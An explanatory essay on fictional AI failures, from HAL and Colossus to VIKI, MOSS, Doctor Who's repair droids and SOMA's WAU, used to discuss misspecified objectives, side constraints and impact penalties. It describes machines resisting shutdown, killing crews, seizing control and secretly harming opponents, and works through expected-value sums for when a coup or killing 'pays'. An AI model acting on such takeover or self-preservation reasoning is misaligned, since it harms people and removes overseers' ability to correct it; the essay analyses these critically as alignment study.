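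A ban on killing would have saved the crew but left HAL's orders in conflict. HAL would still have been lying to people it was supposed to inform, and its mistakes might have kept getting worse. The planners also needed to tell HAL which order took priority when two conflicted, or whom to ask.

### Dennett's defence of HAL

The philosopher Daniel Dennett considered whether HAL was guilty of murder in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (Dennett, 1997), a chapter of *HAL's Legacy* that the MIT Press Reader later excerpted as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). Murder requires a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, but the killer doesn't have to feel anything. A purpose and relevant beliefs can be enough, and Dennett thought that some real computers already had simple versions of both. He pointed to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996. Dennett credited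 the win to Deep Blue rather than to its designers, because they hadn't found the winning moves.

Dennett argued that a morally responsible agent must be able to have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Deep Blue showed little sign of this ability, but HAL shows it when telling Bowman about a suspicion it can't get rid of. HAL has noticed one of its own thoughts and wishes the thought would go away.

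HAL could therefore be a murderer, and Dennett reviewed the excuses a court might accept. HAL may have had something like an emotional breakdown, or its training may have left it unable to respond to reasons, as brainwashing might. The only evidence Dennett saw for the second excuse was HAL's mistake about the antenna, which he considered the weakest point in Clarke's story. He argued that HAL must sometimes be wrong because it relies on heuristics, shortcuts that save time by skipping some possibilities, so Clarke shouldn't have made it supposedly foolproof.

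Dennett's other defence of HAL was duress. Bowman removes HAL's memory modules without smashing them, which Dennett compared to putting somebody in an indefinite coma. He called that assault rather than murder. But HAL may not have known that anyone could wake it again, and Dennett suggested that in that case we might blame its trainers for not telling it.

The invented station gives this suggestion some support. When a locked-in crew had a 10 per cent chance of shutting the computer down for good, venting the air beat locking them in by 95.4 to 86.4. Suppose the crew would turn the computer back on after five of the 100 hours. A shutdown would then cost it 5 per cent of its score, leaving 91.2, and the expected score for locking them in becomes

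0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 91.2 = 95.52

That is just higher than the figure for venting. With a ten-hour shutdown, the figure falls to 95.04, and the computer again chooses to kill the crew. Telling a machine that it will be restarted can help, but in this example only if the shutdown is short.

Self-defence is a poor excuse for killing three sleeping people, but Dennett made one more argument in HAL's defence that might cover those deaths too. If HAL believed that disconnecting it would endanger the whole mission, it was like a person who has devoted his life to a mission and thinks it matters more than anything else. Much of the blame then seems to fall on the people who taught HAL to value the mission so highly.

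### Whose orders does HAL obey?

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) uses the film to argue that obedient AI may be more dangerous than rebellious AI. On this view, HAL is chilling because it followed its mission logic to the point of killing the crew, whereas Skynet represents rebellion. Brookings compares HAL to a genie that grants wishes literally, to trading algorithms that set off a sudden market crash, and to YouTube's recommender, which promoted controversy because that kept people watching. It urges policymakers to focus less on whether machines are conscious and more on testing them before release, reporting incidents and assigning liability.

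Those recommendations don't depend on HAL, which is an awkward example. The trading algorithms and the recommender each pursued a proxy objective too well, much like Wiener's bottle factory, whereas HAL had conflicting orders. Brookings describes such systems as executing their objectives perfectly, but HAL's trouble starts when it misdiagnoses an antenna. Williamson's humanoids would have illustrated the danger of obedience better.

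An obvious objection to calling HAL obedient is that it also disobeys. HAL says its best-known line, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that", when it refuses a direct order from the only conscious astronaut left. Anyone who still calls HAL obedient has to say whose orders it is following.

In the film, HAL could be obeying Mission Control, whose orders presumably outrank the crew's. AUTO, the autopilot in *WALL-E*, which the filmmakers modelled partly on HAL, defies its captain on similar grounds. But this explanation fails for the novel, where Mission Control itself calls for HAL's disconnection and the antenna loses contact with Earth mid-message. By then HAL is defying everyone with authority over it and can claim only to be following the instructions those same people gave it before launch.

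The Brookings argument is reasonable if obedience means loyalty to the original orders. A machine can follow those orders faithfully while ignoring the people who gave them, as the humanoids did with Sledge. The planners could have given HAL a rule that a later instruction to stop always overrides the mission. That rule would probably have been enough if HAL was only following orders, but HAL might have ignored it if he was terrified of disconnection. In either case, Bowman survives because he can open the ship's emergency airlock from outside with his pod's mechanical arms and pull out HAL's memory by hand.

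## Colossus, VIKI and MOSS: protecting humanity at the expense of people

HAL killed the people who could have stopped its mission, but it did not see humanity as a threat. Colossus, VIKI and MOSS are responsible for far more than a ship, and all three conclude that the danger comes from people themselves. Each has an aggregate objective, a goal for a whole such as humanity or civilisation, which permits sacrificing individual people.

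### Colossus: peace by threat

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the President of a future North American state hands control of the nuclear arsenal to a computer inside the Rocky Mountains. Charles Forbin, who designed it, has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President is glad to be rid of the burden. Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) gives the computer its own reactor and a radioactive moat so that nobody can interfere with it.

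Shutting everyone out makes some sense for a machine built for deterrence. A threat to retaliate is most convincing if the enemy believes nobody can call it off, and saboteurs could target an off switch. But the designers have also locked themselves out, as Sledge did when he built Williamson's humanoids.

Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and asks for a link to it. Within a short time the two computers are exchanging mathematics that no human can follow. When the alarmed leaders cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. The leaders give in. In the film, Colossus then intercepts the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys an oil field and a nearby town. (In the novel, the computers shoot down both missiles, and the explosions still kill thousands.)

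The film's Colossus merges with Guardian and tells both governments to aim their missiles at the countries it doesn't yet control. Forbin's side sees a chance to swap the detonation triggers for fakes while the missiles are being re-aimed. Colossus, which has been watching them, sets off two of the missiles, killing thousands, to teach people that it does "not tolerate interference". In a worldwide broadcast, it announces that it has prevented war, as its makers designed it to.

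That claim is true in a narrow sense, because two countries can't fight a nuclear war if one computer controls both arsenals. Avoiding war was a proxy objective for what the President wanted, which presumably included staying alive and governing his own country. A warhead that Colossus detonates as punishment kills people without starting a war, so the deaths don't affect that measure.

The sabotage would also have made nuclear war less likely, since fake triggers can't set off a warhead. Colossus can't allow it because threats are its only means of enforcing the peace. Keeping the missiles in working order has become an instrumental goal, and thousands of people die as a result.

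A misspecified objective does not explain everything Colossus does next. It promises to raise humankind to new heights under its absolute rule, calls freedom an illusion, and tells Forbin that people will come to love it. An order to prevent war requires none of this, so by the end Colossus looks more like a dictator pursuing its own programme. It might even keep some of its promises. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) points out that a superintelligence that enslaved people in boot camps might keep them in excellent physical condition but a terrible emotional state.

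Scott and Yampolskiy also separate accidental failures, which nobody could reasonably have foreseen, from negligent ones, which somebody could have. Forbin's doubts in the novel make Colossus a negligent failure. Colossus predicts that Forbin will love it, and he answers "Never!" in the film, while the novel ends with a less certain "Never?"

### From "a human being" to "humanity"

Isaac Asimov began writing robot stories around 1940 partly because he was tired of robots that turned on their creators. He thought that people who understood the dangers of a machine could build safeguards into it. His Three Laws of Robotics first appeared together in the story "Runaround" (1942). In outline, they are:

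1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

The First Law forbids robots to harm people and requires them to rescue people in danger. Asimov added the duty to rescue because of a poem in which Arthur Hugh Clough mocks people who think it is enough not to kill, without trying very hard to keep others alive.

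"Little Lost Robot" (1947) shows the purpose of each half of Asimov's First Law, the ban on harming people and the duty to prevent harm. People in the story work near radiation that is safe for them in short doses but ruins a robot's brain. The robots keep destroying themselves by rushing in to save workers who aren't in danger, so the makers build some robots with only the ban. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above somebody, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. It would break no law, because letting go was harmless while the robot could still catch the weight, and the ban doesn't cover failing to act.

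Both halves protect individual people. That changes in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, when four computers called the Machines run the world's economy. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, finds that the Machines have been making small errors. Several of the people and companies harmed have ties to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. Byerley suspects that the Society is disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and he wants to suppress it.

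The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the errors are deliberate. On her account, the Machines have worked out that humanity needs them, so they are damaging their opponents' careers and businesses to stay in charge. They keep this secret because people would resent it. Calvin infers that they now follow a First Law with "humanity" in place of "a human being".

Byerley is horrified that people have lost any say in their future. Calvin replies that they never had one, because economic forces and scarce resources had always decided it for them, and she thinks the change may be wonderful. Asimov doesn't settle the argument. The peace and prosperity are real, and the harm is mild. But the Machines are secretly removing their political opponents, and Byerley cannot check whether they are right about what is good for humanity, so he has to rely on Calvin's confidence in them.

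In Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, a detective reflects that a robot couldn't harm a person unless it was clever enough to see that the harm served humankind in the long run. Jacques Brécard's 1956 French translation turns this thought into an explicit exception to the First Law.

Asimov made protecting humanity a law of its own in *Robots and Empire* (1985), where the robot R. Daneel Olivaw names it the Zeroth Law because it outranks the other three. Under this law, a robot may not harm humanity, or let humanity come to harm by doing nothing. Daneel's friend R. Giskard Reventlov is the first to act on it. He lets a plot to make Earth slowly radioactive go ahead because he expects it to drive people out to settle the galaxy. He can't be certain that this is for the best, and the doubt destroys his brain.

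In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set thousands of years later, Daneel admits that the law never worked in practice. He explains that a robot can judge an injury to one person, but "Humanity is an abstraction". To judge whether humanity gains or loses from an action, a machine needs an estimate of all the action's consequences, and Giskard had no such estimate.

### VIKI's argument

Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004) gives the Machines' reasoning to VIKI, the central computer of a robot manufacturer in Chicago in 2035. VIKI controls the company's newest household robots over a network and has them destroy the older models, impose a curfew and attack anyone who resists. It tells the detective Del Spooner that "to protect humanity, some humans must be sacrificed," because people wage wars, poison the Earth and can't be trusted with their own survival.

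Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Robots must keep humanity from harm, and this duty overrides their duties to any one person.
2. If people stay free, their wars and pollution will do humanity enormous harm.
3. Robots can prevent that harm only by taking control.
4. Taking control will do humanity less harm than it prevents.
5. Therefore, robots must take control, even if they have to kill people who resist.

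The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 1 isn't in the Three Laws. VIKI says its understanding of the laws has evolved, but as written they forbid injuring a human being, and its robots attack people. A company that wanted its robots to weigh lives against one another would have had to add that rule.

Premise 3 is doubtful even within the film. VIKI could publish its forecasts, refuse to help with weapons, or have its robots clean up the pollution, but it tries none of these before the curfew. Asimov's Machines achieve their aims by causing a few people to lose their positions, so either they are much more capable than VIKI or VIKI uses far more force than it needs.

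The film clearly presents VIKI as the villain. Robots fight crowds in the streets, then become harmless again as soon as Spooner destroys VIKI. But the film doesn't portray robots in general as a threat. Dorfling (2020), in *Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that its humanlike robot hero, Sonny, keeps the film from becoming too pessimistic about technology.

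Sonny, whose maker left him able to disobey the Three Laws, tells VIKI that he sees the logic of its plan but finds it too heartless. This is an odd reply for the film to rely on, because if the logic were sound, the plan would save the most people and stopping it would be a disaster. The film rejects VIKI's conclusion without showing which premise is false.

### How much depends on the forecast

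If leaving people free will lead to 1,000,000 deaths and a coup will lead to 10,000, a machine that minimizes total deaths will choose the coup because it results in 990,000 fewer. A rule against harming any individual would prevent the machine from making that choice.

These figures treat the million deaths as certain. If VIKI's forecast has a probability *p* of being right, and otherwise the coup saves nobody, the coup is worthwhile on a sum of lives when

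*p* × 1,000,000 > 10,000

which means whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. VIKI could be 98 per cent sure that the catastrophe will never happen and still have reason to seize power. If the danger is the death of all 8 billion people on Earth, a probability above 1 in 800,000 is enough. Nobody has a record of past forecasts that could tell a machine whether such a danger has a chance of 1 in 800,000 or 1 in 8 million, but the first figure is where a coup breaks even and the second rules it out.

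The result also depends on how far off the danger is. The table is based on the assumption that the forecast's chance of being right halves with each extra decade until the danger, while the 10,000 deaths in the coup happen now.

| Years until the million deaths | Chance that the forecast holds | Expected lives saved | After subtracting the coup's 10,000 deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50% | 500,000 | 490,000 |
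| 30 | 12.5% | 125,000 | 115,000 |
| 60 | 1.6% | 15,600 | 5,600 |
| 70 | 0.8% | 7,800 | −2,200 |

A small change in how much the machine trusts its forecasts would move the turning point by decades. Very distant dangers therefore do little to justify a coup unless the machine is extraordinarily good at prediction or the number of lives at stake is enormous, as it always is in arguments about the survival of humanity.

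Premise 4 also depends on a forecast. Suppose the million deaths are certain after all, but the coup may set off a war that kills 5 million people. If the chance of that war is above 19.8 per cent, the coup is expected to kill more people than it saves. VIKI has presumably never staged a coup, so it has little evidence for estimating that chance.

A machine that takes control also removes the evidence that could prove it wrong. Once VIKI rules, nobody can see what free people would have done. VIKI can credit its rule for any peace that follows and treat riots as evidence that people are as dangerous as it feared. Colossus's claim that it has prevented war is equally hard to check.

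### MOSS and the ark

In Frant Gwo's film *The Wandering Earth* (2019), loosely based on a story by Liu Cixin, the expanding Sun threatens the Earth, and a world government uses 10,000 giant engines to push the planet towards another star. A space station run by a computer called MOSS flies ahead of the Earth. When Jupiter's gravity pulls the planet off course, MOSS decides to abandon it and turn the station into an ark. According to Area Thirty Three's *Hope is the Only Way to Guide Us Home*, an essay on the film, the station carries 300,000 human embryos, 100 million crop seeds, DNA maps of all known animals and plants, and digital libraries.

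MOSS puts the crew into hibernation. The astronaut Liu Peiqiang breaks out, and the station's automatic defences kill a Russian colleague who joins him. Meanwhile, rescue teams on Earth try to ignite the mixture of Jupiter's gases and the Earth's air so that the blast will push the planet clear, but their flame falls short. Liu disables MOSS by starting a fire, and MOSS remarks in parting that it was too much to hope for people to stay rational forever. Liu then flies the station into the flame, which saves the Earth but destroys the ark.

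Whether Liu is being irrational depends on what the machine should be adding up. Assume that 3.5 billion people are still alive on Earth, that they will all die if Liu does nothing, and that his plan works with probability *p* but always costs the ark. If the aim is to save living people, and each embryo counts as a person, the plan is worthwhile when

*p* × 3,500,000,000 > 300,000

so odds of about 1 in 11,700 are enough. If the aim is for human civilisation to continue somewhere, 3.5 billion people count for no more than a successful colony. Give the ark an 80 per cent chance of founding one, and Liu should leave it alone unless *p* is above 80 per cent. For any chance between those two figures, a machine that counts people will burn the ark and a machine that protects civilisation will let the Earth go.

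There is an argument for the second answer. A colony that began with 300,000 embryos might eventually have as many descendants as the Earth would have had, so someone who gives future people equal weight could end up close to MOSS's position. But the 3.5 billion people on Earth would not expect a machine looking after their civilisation to treat them as replaceable.

Ohio State University's guide to the film cites MOSS as a case of conflict between people and technology, because people must eliminate it before they can save the Earth. MOSS is still the least hostile of these machines, because the threat to the Earth comes from Jupiter and MOSS has some reason to think the Earth is lost.

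The prequel, *The Wandering Earth 2* (2023), makes it far more sinister. In a scene during the credits, the computer, until then called the 550W, gives its name as MOSS and reveals that it has had a part in all the major crises. It is talking to a digital copy of Tu Hengyu, an engineer who uploaded a recording of his mind before he drowned. Peliplat's review, *The Wandering Earth II*, gives the key line in English as "The best way to continue human civilization is to destroy you". That wording may not match the Chinese dialogue exactly, and the English "you" could mean Tu alone, but the rest of the scene suggests that MOSS means people in general.

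The film's Digital Life Project helps explain the line, which otherwise sounds like a contradiction because a civilisation needs somebody to carry it on. The project would have copied people's minds into computers, and Tu's copy shows that the technology works in the story. If "civilisation" includes digital copies, MOSS could destroy every living body and still claim to have met its objective.

*The Ignition of Species Being*, a Marxist essay on the prequel, offers a gentler explanation of the crises. On this reading, MOSS has learned that it can control people only by distracting them from fighting each other, so it creates external dangers that force them to cooperate. The plot partly supports this, because quarrelling governments pool their nuclear weapons once the Moon starts falling towards the Earth, but the explanation is hard to reconcile with the plan to destroy people. On either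 reading, MOSS is willing to kill a great many people for the sake of humanity as a whole. The first part of a third film, due in February 2027, may settle what MOSS wants.

### Limits on actions

A goal ranks all available actions by their results, whereas a constraint removes some actions before the ranking starts. If VIKI's goal is to minimize the number of people who come to harm, the coup ranks first. If VIKI also has a constraint against harming anybody, the coup is ruled out, and VIKI must choose the best remaining action, which might be a public warning. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

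The rules "keep killings to a minimum" and "don't kill" require opposite actions from a machine that could prevent two murders by committing one, but they are easy to confuse because they sound alike.

A heavy fixed penalty isn't a constraint either, because a large enough forecast of deaths prevented will outweigh it. Suppose VIKI's makers tell it to count each death it causes as 100 deaths. The coup's 10,000 deaths then weigh as much as the million it would prevent, and VIKI has no reason to prefer it. But if the forecast rises to 2 million, VIKI will prefer the coup again. The company with the space station found the same problem on a smaller scale.

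A constraint against harming people would have stopped VIKI's street battles and Colossus's punishments. It would do much less to stop MOSS from abandoning the Earth in the first film, because leaving would not injure anyone directly, even though Jupiter would then destroy the people left behind. Stopping MOSS would take something like the other half of the First Law, the duty to rescue people, which VIKI used to justify taking control. Designers who removed that duty to guard against a machine like VIKI would also remove the constraint that could stop one like MOSS.

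A constraint requires less forecasting than a goal because the machine only has to predict what its own action will do to people. It still has to estimate risk, since almost anything a robot does, such as driving a car, carries a tiny chance of killing somebody. If the constraint forbids every such risk, the robot can do almost nothing. A looser rule might permit any action with less than a 1 in a million chance of causing a death, but a fleet of robots that takes 10 million such actions could then kill up to ten people on average without breaking it.

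The main objection to absolute constraints is that they can themselves cause disasters. For example, a defence computer might be able to stop a missile heading for a city of a million people only by launching an interceptor whose wreckage will kill a farmer. A strict rule against harming any individual would make the computer let the missile through, so a designer who insists on the rule has to accept that a million people may die.

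A common compromise is to lift the constraint when enough lives are at stake, say more than 100,000. The computer is then allowed to save the city. But VIKI's forecast of a million deaths also meets that threshold, so the compromise protects people from a coup only if someone other than VIKI judges whether the forecast is reliable.

When a missile is in the air, people may have no time to decide, so the machine's makers have to choose in advance which mistake they would rather risk. VIKI had more time, because wars and pollution do their damage over years. It could have shown people its forecast and let them argue about it. They might have ignored the warning, but they would still have been free to change their minds, which they can't do after a coup.

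## The Doctor Who repair droids and the WAU in SOMA: people used as material

In "The Girl in the Fireplace", an episode of the British television series *Doctor Who* written by Steven Moffat and first broadcast by the BBC in May 2006, repair droids use a crew of more than fifty as parts for the ship. Unlike VIKI and Colossus, which took control because they considered people dangerous, the droids have no opinion of people.

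### A ship with no spare parts

The Doctor, a time traveller, arrives with his companions Rose and Mickey on a ship drifting in deep space in the 51st century. Nobody is alive on board, and there is a smell of roasting meat. Rose and Mickey find a camera with a human eye in it and a human heart wired into the machinery. According to the transcript in TARDIS Guide's *The Girl in the Fireplace*, this is what has happened from the droids' side:

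1. An ion storm knocks out 82 per cent of the ship's systems.
2. The droids, whose job is to repair the ship, have no spare parts.
3. They use the crew's organs as components.
4. They still lack a command circuit, and they settle on the brain of Madame de Pompadour, the mistress of King Louis XV.
5. They run the engines at full power to open windows into eighteenth-century France, and search her life for the right moment to take her head.

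The Doctor asks a droid why the repairs have taken more than a year and what happened to the crew. The droid gives the same answer to both questions: "We did not have the parts." The Doctor works out that the droids used the crew as parts, and he blames an omission in their instructions: "No one told it the crew weren't on the menu."

The crew couldn't have saved themselves by offering to leave, because everyone who left would have taken a heart and two eyes that the ship could use. Surrender wouldn't have helped either, because the droids needed parts, and obedience didn't supply them. Colossus, by contrast, mostly spares people who obey it. When Madame de Pompadour tells the droids that she has no desire to set foot on their ship, one of them replies, "We do not require your feet."

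The droids fight back when somebody interferes. One slashes at the Doctor with a blade, and after he turns them all off at a console, the switch moves itself back to "on". Omohundro's argument applies here, since a droid that is off can't repair anything. Still, nothing in the episode suggests that the crew died because they resisted. The droids also obey Reinette when her orders barely hinder their task. One answers the Doctor's questions on her order and leaves the room when she tells it to. Once the Doctor has cut them off from the ship for good, they wind down without attacking anyone else.

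### Why they want Madame de Pompadour

The droids make a separate mistake in choosing the last part. The ship is 37 years old, and they believe Reinette's brain will be compatible with it when she is 37 too. Their damaged equipment can't find the right year directly, so they visit her at different ages, scan her brain and declare her "incomplete". When she objects, a droid insists that she and the ship are the same.

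The Doctor never finds out why the droids need Madame de Pompadour in particular. He guesses that damage to the computer's memory banks confused them. *We did not have the parts*, a page on Doctor Who's official website, gives this as the definite cause. The final shot gives viewers another clue by showing the ship's name, SS *Madame de Pompadour*, which the droids apparently mistook for a specification.

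A better order wouldn't have corrected that belief, although it could have stopped the droids from acting on it. Droids with perfect memories and the same order could still have used the crew as parts. The Doctor also points out that the power they used to reach France could have taken them to a repair yard. The droids plan poorly despite their surgical skill, so their misspecified objective doesn't explain everything that goes wrong.

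### What the WAU counts as alive

In Frictional Games' horror game *SOMA* (2015), a machine also rebuilds human bodies, but to keep people alive. The player controls Simon Jarrett, who has a brain scan in 2015 and wakes up in 2104 in PATHOS-II, a research station on the Atlantic floor. An artificial intelligence called the WAU, short for Warden Unit, runs the station.

*Timeline of events in SOMA*, a fan-made chronology that quotes the game's documents, describes how the WAU came to run without external control. Johan Ross, the scientist in charge of it, persuades an engineer to turn off all the external control systems and is pleased with the results. In January 2103 a comet destroys all life on the Earth's surface. A few days later, Ross notes that the WAU is still running the climate and life support but has begun "redefining its protocol".

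The station's crew are the last people alive. The WAU spreads structure gel, a material that can repair machines and revive dead tissue, through the pipes and walls. It also copies the minds of people who use the station's pilot seats, which were meant for steering robots, and loads the copies into machines. According to SOMA Wiki, a fan-run encyclopedia, the WAU has no malice and no proper definition of the human condition.

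SOMA's creative director, Thomas Grip, described the WAU's reasoning in Kotaku Australia's *Some players are rooting for the bad guy as humanity’s last hope*. The WAU had to preserve life, and it settled for "keep all these people breathing and thinking". If people also needed happiness, it could inject them with drugs, much as Williamson's humanoids used surgery.

The table's description of what the WAU treats as success comes from SOMA Wiki and LP Archive, a site of annotated playthroughs. The ARK in the fourth row is a satellite containing a simulated world. The engineer Catherine Chun built it to carry copies of the crew's minds into space.

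| Person | What the WAU does | What it preserves | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amy Azzaro, badly injured | Gives her artificial lungs and fuses her to one of its growths | Her life | Freedom to move |
| Crew members at site Theta | Holds them in a dreamlike state | Living bodies and some experience | Waking life |
| Two men who died at site Tau | Revives their bodies in bed | Bodily functions | Apparently, consciousness |
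| Robin Bass, dead by suicide | Runs a copy of her mind in a robot | Memory and speech | A human body, and the knowledge that she isn't on the ARK |
| Simon Jarrett, dead since 2015 | Runs a copy of his mind in a dead woman's body | Memory, reason and movement | His own body |

Grip's phrase was "breathing *and* thinking", but most of these cases involve only one of the two. The robot with Bass's memories thinks but doesn't breathe, while the men at Tau may be breathing without thinking. The WAU behaves as if either were enough. Ross sees the problem too late and asks in a log, "Would walking corpses do?" He decides that nobody can trust a machine to answer that, and spends the rest of the game trying to destroy the WAU, whose controls he had removed.

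The WAU fell into a low-energy state after the comet, and scarcity makes its definition of human life matter more. Suppose a station has enough power to let 5 people live normally, to keep 20 unconscious bodies alive, or to run 100 copied minds in robots. Without making any calculation error, a machine that counts people who are awake in their own bodies will choose the 5, one that counts beating hearts will choose the 20, and one that counts running minds will choose the 100.

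### Is the WAU a failure?

Some players think the WAU deserves more time. In the fullest defence, a player on the developer's forum argues that the confused robots are failed experiments on the way to Simon, who has a sound mind and a working body (1minus1is0 (2015), in *[MASSIVE PLOT SPOILER DISCUSSION]*). On this view, the WAU almost never turns off a running mind, treats each copy as a separate person, and keeps backups. Given a few more years, it could fill the station with people like Simon, who could survive where ordinary humans can't.

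Much of this is guesswork, and another player in the thread complained that it read like fan fiction. But the game's setting supports part of the argument. The surface is dead, the station is falling apart, and only the WAU has a method that could produce new people. Grip told Kotaku Australia that he hadn't written the game with this reading in mind and had never shared it, but he thought the argument was pretty good.

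A third player in the thread offered Amy Azzaro as reason enough to stop the WAU, which kept her alive though nobody had asked her whether she wanted to live like that.

The deaths at site Omicron are even harder to defend. In January 2104, a surge from the WAU overloads the devices implanted in the staff there and makes their heads explode, killing most of the people left on the station. LP Archive describes this as a deliberate attempt to stop a dispatcher from carrying poisoned gel to the WAU's core. SOMA Wiki leaves open whether it was an accident caused by the WAU's efforts to revive Ross.

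The WAU, a machine for preserving humanity, killed most of the humans it had left, whether deliberately or not. It failed by its own standard unless stored copies count as people. 1minus1is0 relies on this exception to argue that the WAU had to kill the staff to protect all the minds inside it, but later in the thread concedes that the deaths may have been an accident. The argument for killing the staff has the same form as MOSS's case for abandoning the Earth to save the ark.

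The WAU is harder to condemn for confusing copies with people because the crew did something similar. Their plan for survival, the ARK, also consists of copies, and the originals stay behind to die. Several crew members killed themselves after their scans. The first, Mark Sarang, had persuaded others that a person who died at the moment of copying would carry on inside the ARK. The Bullet Points Monthly essay *a difference in the end soma* (2024) calls the ARK a desperate attempt at continuity and asks when the will to survive becomes grotesque.

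Chun's volunteers agreed to be scanned for the ARK, and their copies wake up in a pleasant landscape, whereas the WAU took scans without asking and put some of them in machines that can barely move. So the better complaint against the WAU is that it ignores what people choose and what their lives are like. Simon's life is fairly good, but Azzaro has a terrible life and no choice about it.

### A missing constraint and an undefined term

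Critical Video Game Studies' *horror as the machine* compares *SOMA* with the *Doctor Who* episode "The Girl in the Fireplace" and takes the episode to show machines delivering "the results we asked for if not quite the ones we wanted". That description fits both stories, but the repair droids and the WAU would need different corrections.

The droids' order covers the ship but doesn't mention people. Adding a rule against using people as parts would have saved everybody. The rule would have to cover all people, because a ban on using the crew would leave Reinette, Rose and Mickey unprotected. The droids could easily apply it, since they can already tell a human heart from a pump.

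The WAU's objective, by contrast, is about people from the start. Adding "do not harm humans" would change very little, because the new rule would depend on the same undefined word, "human". It might even make things worse, because if a robot running a copied mind is human, the rule forbids anyone to turn it off, however much it suffers. The WAU's makers would have to write down what they wanted it to preserve, and the crew's arguments over the ARK suggest that they wouldn't have agreed.

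Inspectors might also have missed the gap when testing the WAU. Before the comet, the people who were breathing were also awake, free to move, and in their own bodies, so a machine that protected any one of these things protected all of them. In CoinRun, the coin and the right-hand wall went together in the same way. Inspectors could have found the droids' fault much more easily by asking what the order allowed the droids to use as spare parts.

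### Charging a machine for side effects

A designer who forgets to protect the crew will probably forget other things too, and AI agents on real repair jobs have destroyed data in the course of the work. Researchers have therefore tried to discourage side effects in general, without listing them one by one. The usual approach subtracts a penalty from the reward for the task:

score(*a*) = *R*(*a*) − β × *d*(*a*, baseline)

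Here *R*(*a*) is the task reward for action *a*, and *d* is the distance between the result and a baseline, such as what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. The weight β is the number of points subtracted for each unit of distance.

Suppose that harvesting the crew earns a repair droid 10 points and has an impact of 8. Waiting for a delivery of parts has an impact of 1 but earns only 4 points, because the ship is out of service for longer. Doing nothing earns 0 points and has an impact of 0.

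| β | Harvest: 10 − 8β | Wait: 4 − β | Do nothing | The droid's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 0 | Harvest |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Wait |
| 5 | −30 | −1 | 0 | Do nothing |

The droid harvests the crew when 10 − 8β is greater than 4 − β, which means when β is below 6/7, or about 0.86. It waits when β is between 6/7 and 4. Above 4, waiting is worse than doing nothing, so the droid does nothing. In the middle range, the penalty saves fifty people even though the order doesn't mention them.

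That range disappears if the ship is carrying something so valuable that an immediate repair earns 40 points. Harvesting then scores 40 − 8β, which beats waiting at every β below about 5.1 and beats doing nothing at every β below 5. The droid therefore kills the crew when β is below 5 and does nothing when β is above 5, so no weight makes it wait. This happens because harvesting now earns 5 points per unit of impact, while waiting earns 4. Once an immediate repair is worth 32 points or more, the designer can't get the right behaviour by adjusting β.

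### How to measure the distance

The figures of 8 and 1 are invented, and a real system would need some way to calculate them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) bases the calculation on which states of the world the machine could still bring about. If the machine can bring about a state in *N* steps, its reachability is γ^*N*, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a state ten steps away scores about 0.35, and a state the machine can never reach scores 0. The penalty depends on how much an action reduces reachability across all possible states, compared with the baseline. A droid that moves a crate can soon move it back, but once the crew are dead, every state in which they are alive scores 0.

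If γ is 1, only whether the machine can ever reach a state matters. Locking the crew in their quarters then carries no penalty, as long as the droid could eventually open the doors. If γ is 0.9, there is a penalty, but perhaps a small one, since the droid can unlock a door in one step.

This measure wouldn't settle the WAU's problem. If running a stored copy brings a dead person back, killing someone who has been scanned is reversible and carries only a small penalty, but if the copy is somebody new, the death is permanent. The designer has to decide what counts as the same person before the machine can calculate the penalty.

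Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The method gives a machine a set of extra goals and penalizes each action according to how much it changes the machine's ability to achieve them. The extra goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated goals produce cautious behaviour that still gets the task done.

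The reasoning is that designers will correct a bad objective when they see its results, but by then the machine may have made the right outcome impossible. A machine that can still pursue many arbitrary goals can often still pursue the one its designers failed to write down. Such a droid could still have been useful to a ship's owner who thought of the missing rule a week after the storm.

Suppose the extra goals are to serve dinner for fifty, reach a repair yard, and keep the corridors clear. The table gives invented scores for how well the droid could achieve each goal after each of three actions.

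| Extra goal | After doing nothing | After fitting a spare part | After harvesting the crew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serve dinner for fifty | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Reach a repair yard | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Keep the corridors clear | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total change, up or down | 0 | 7 | 17 |
| Total of losses only | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Attainable utility preservation counts both gains and losses in ability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that this helps to avoid giving the machine a reason to manipulate particular abilities or cling to them. But the droid also receives a penalty of 7 points for an honest repair, because a working ship can do more than a broken one. Counting only losses would remove that penalty, but it would also reduce the penalty for harvesting the crew from 17 to 6. The choice is awkward in maintenance work, which is meant to restore abilities that the system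 has lost.

These scores also measure what the droid can do, and the crew affect them only when a goal involves people. If the dinner were not one of the goals, harvesting the crew would not lower any score.

Variants of attainable utility preservation compared favourably with a reachability method in Turner's tests, which took place in gridworlds, simple environments made of squares. The tests show that the penalty can change an agent's behaviour without stopping it from acting, but they give little evidence about whether anyone could calculate the penalty for a ship full of people.

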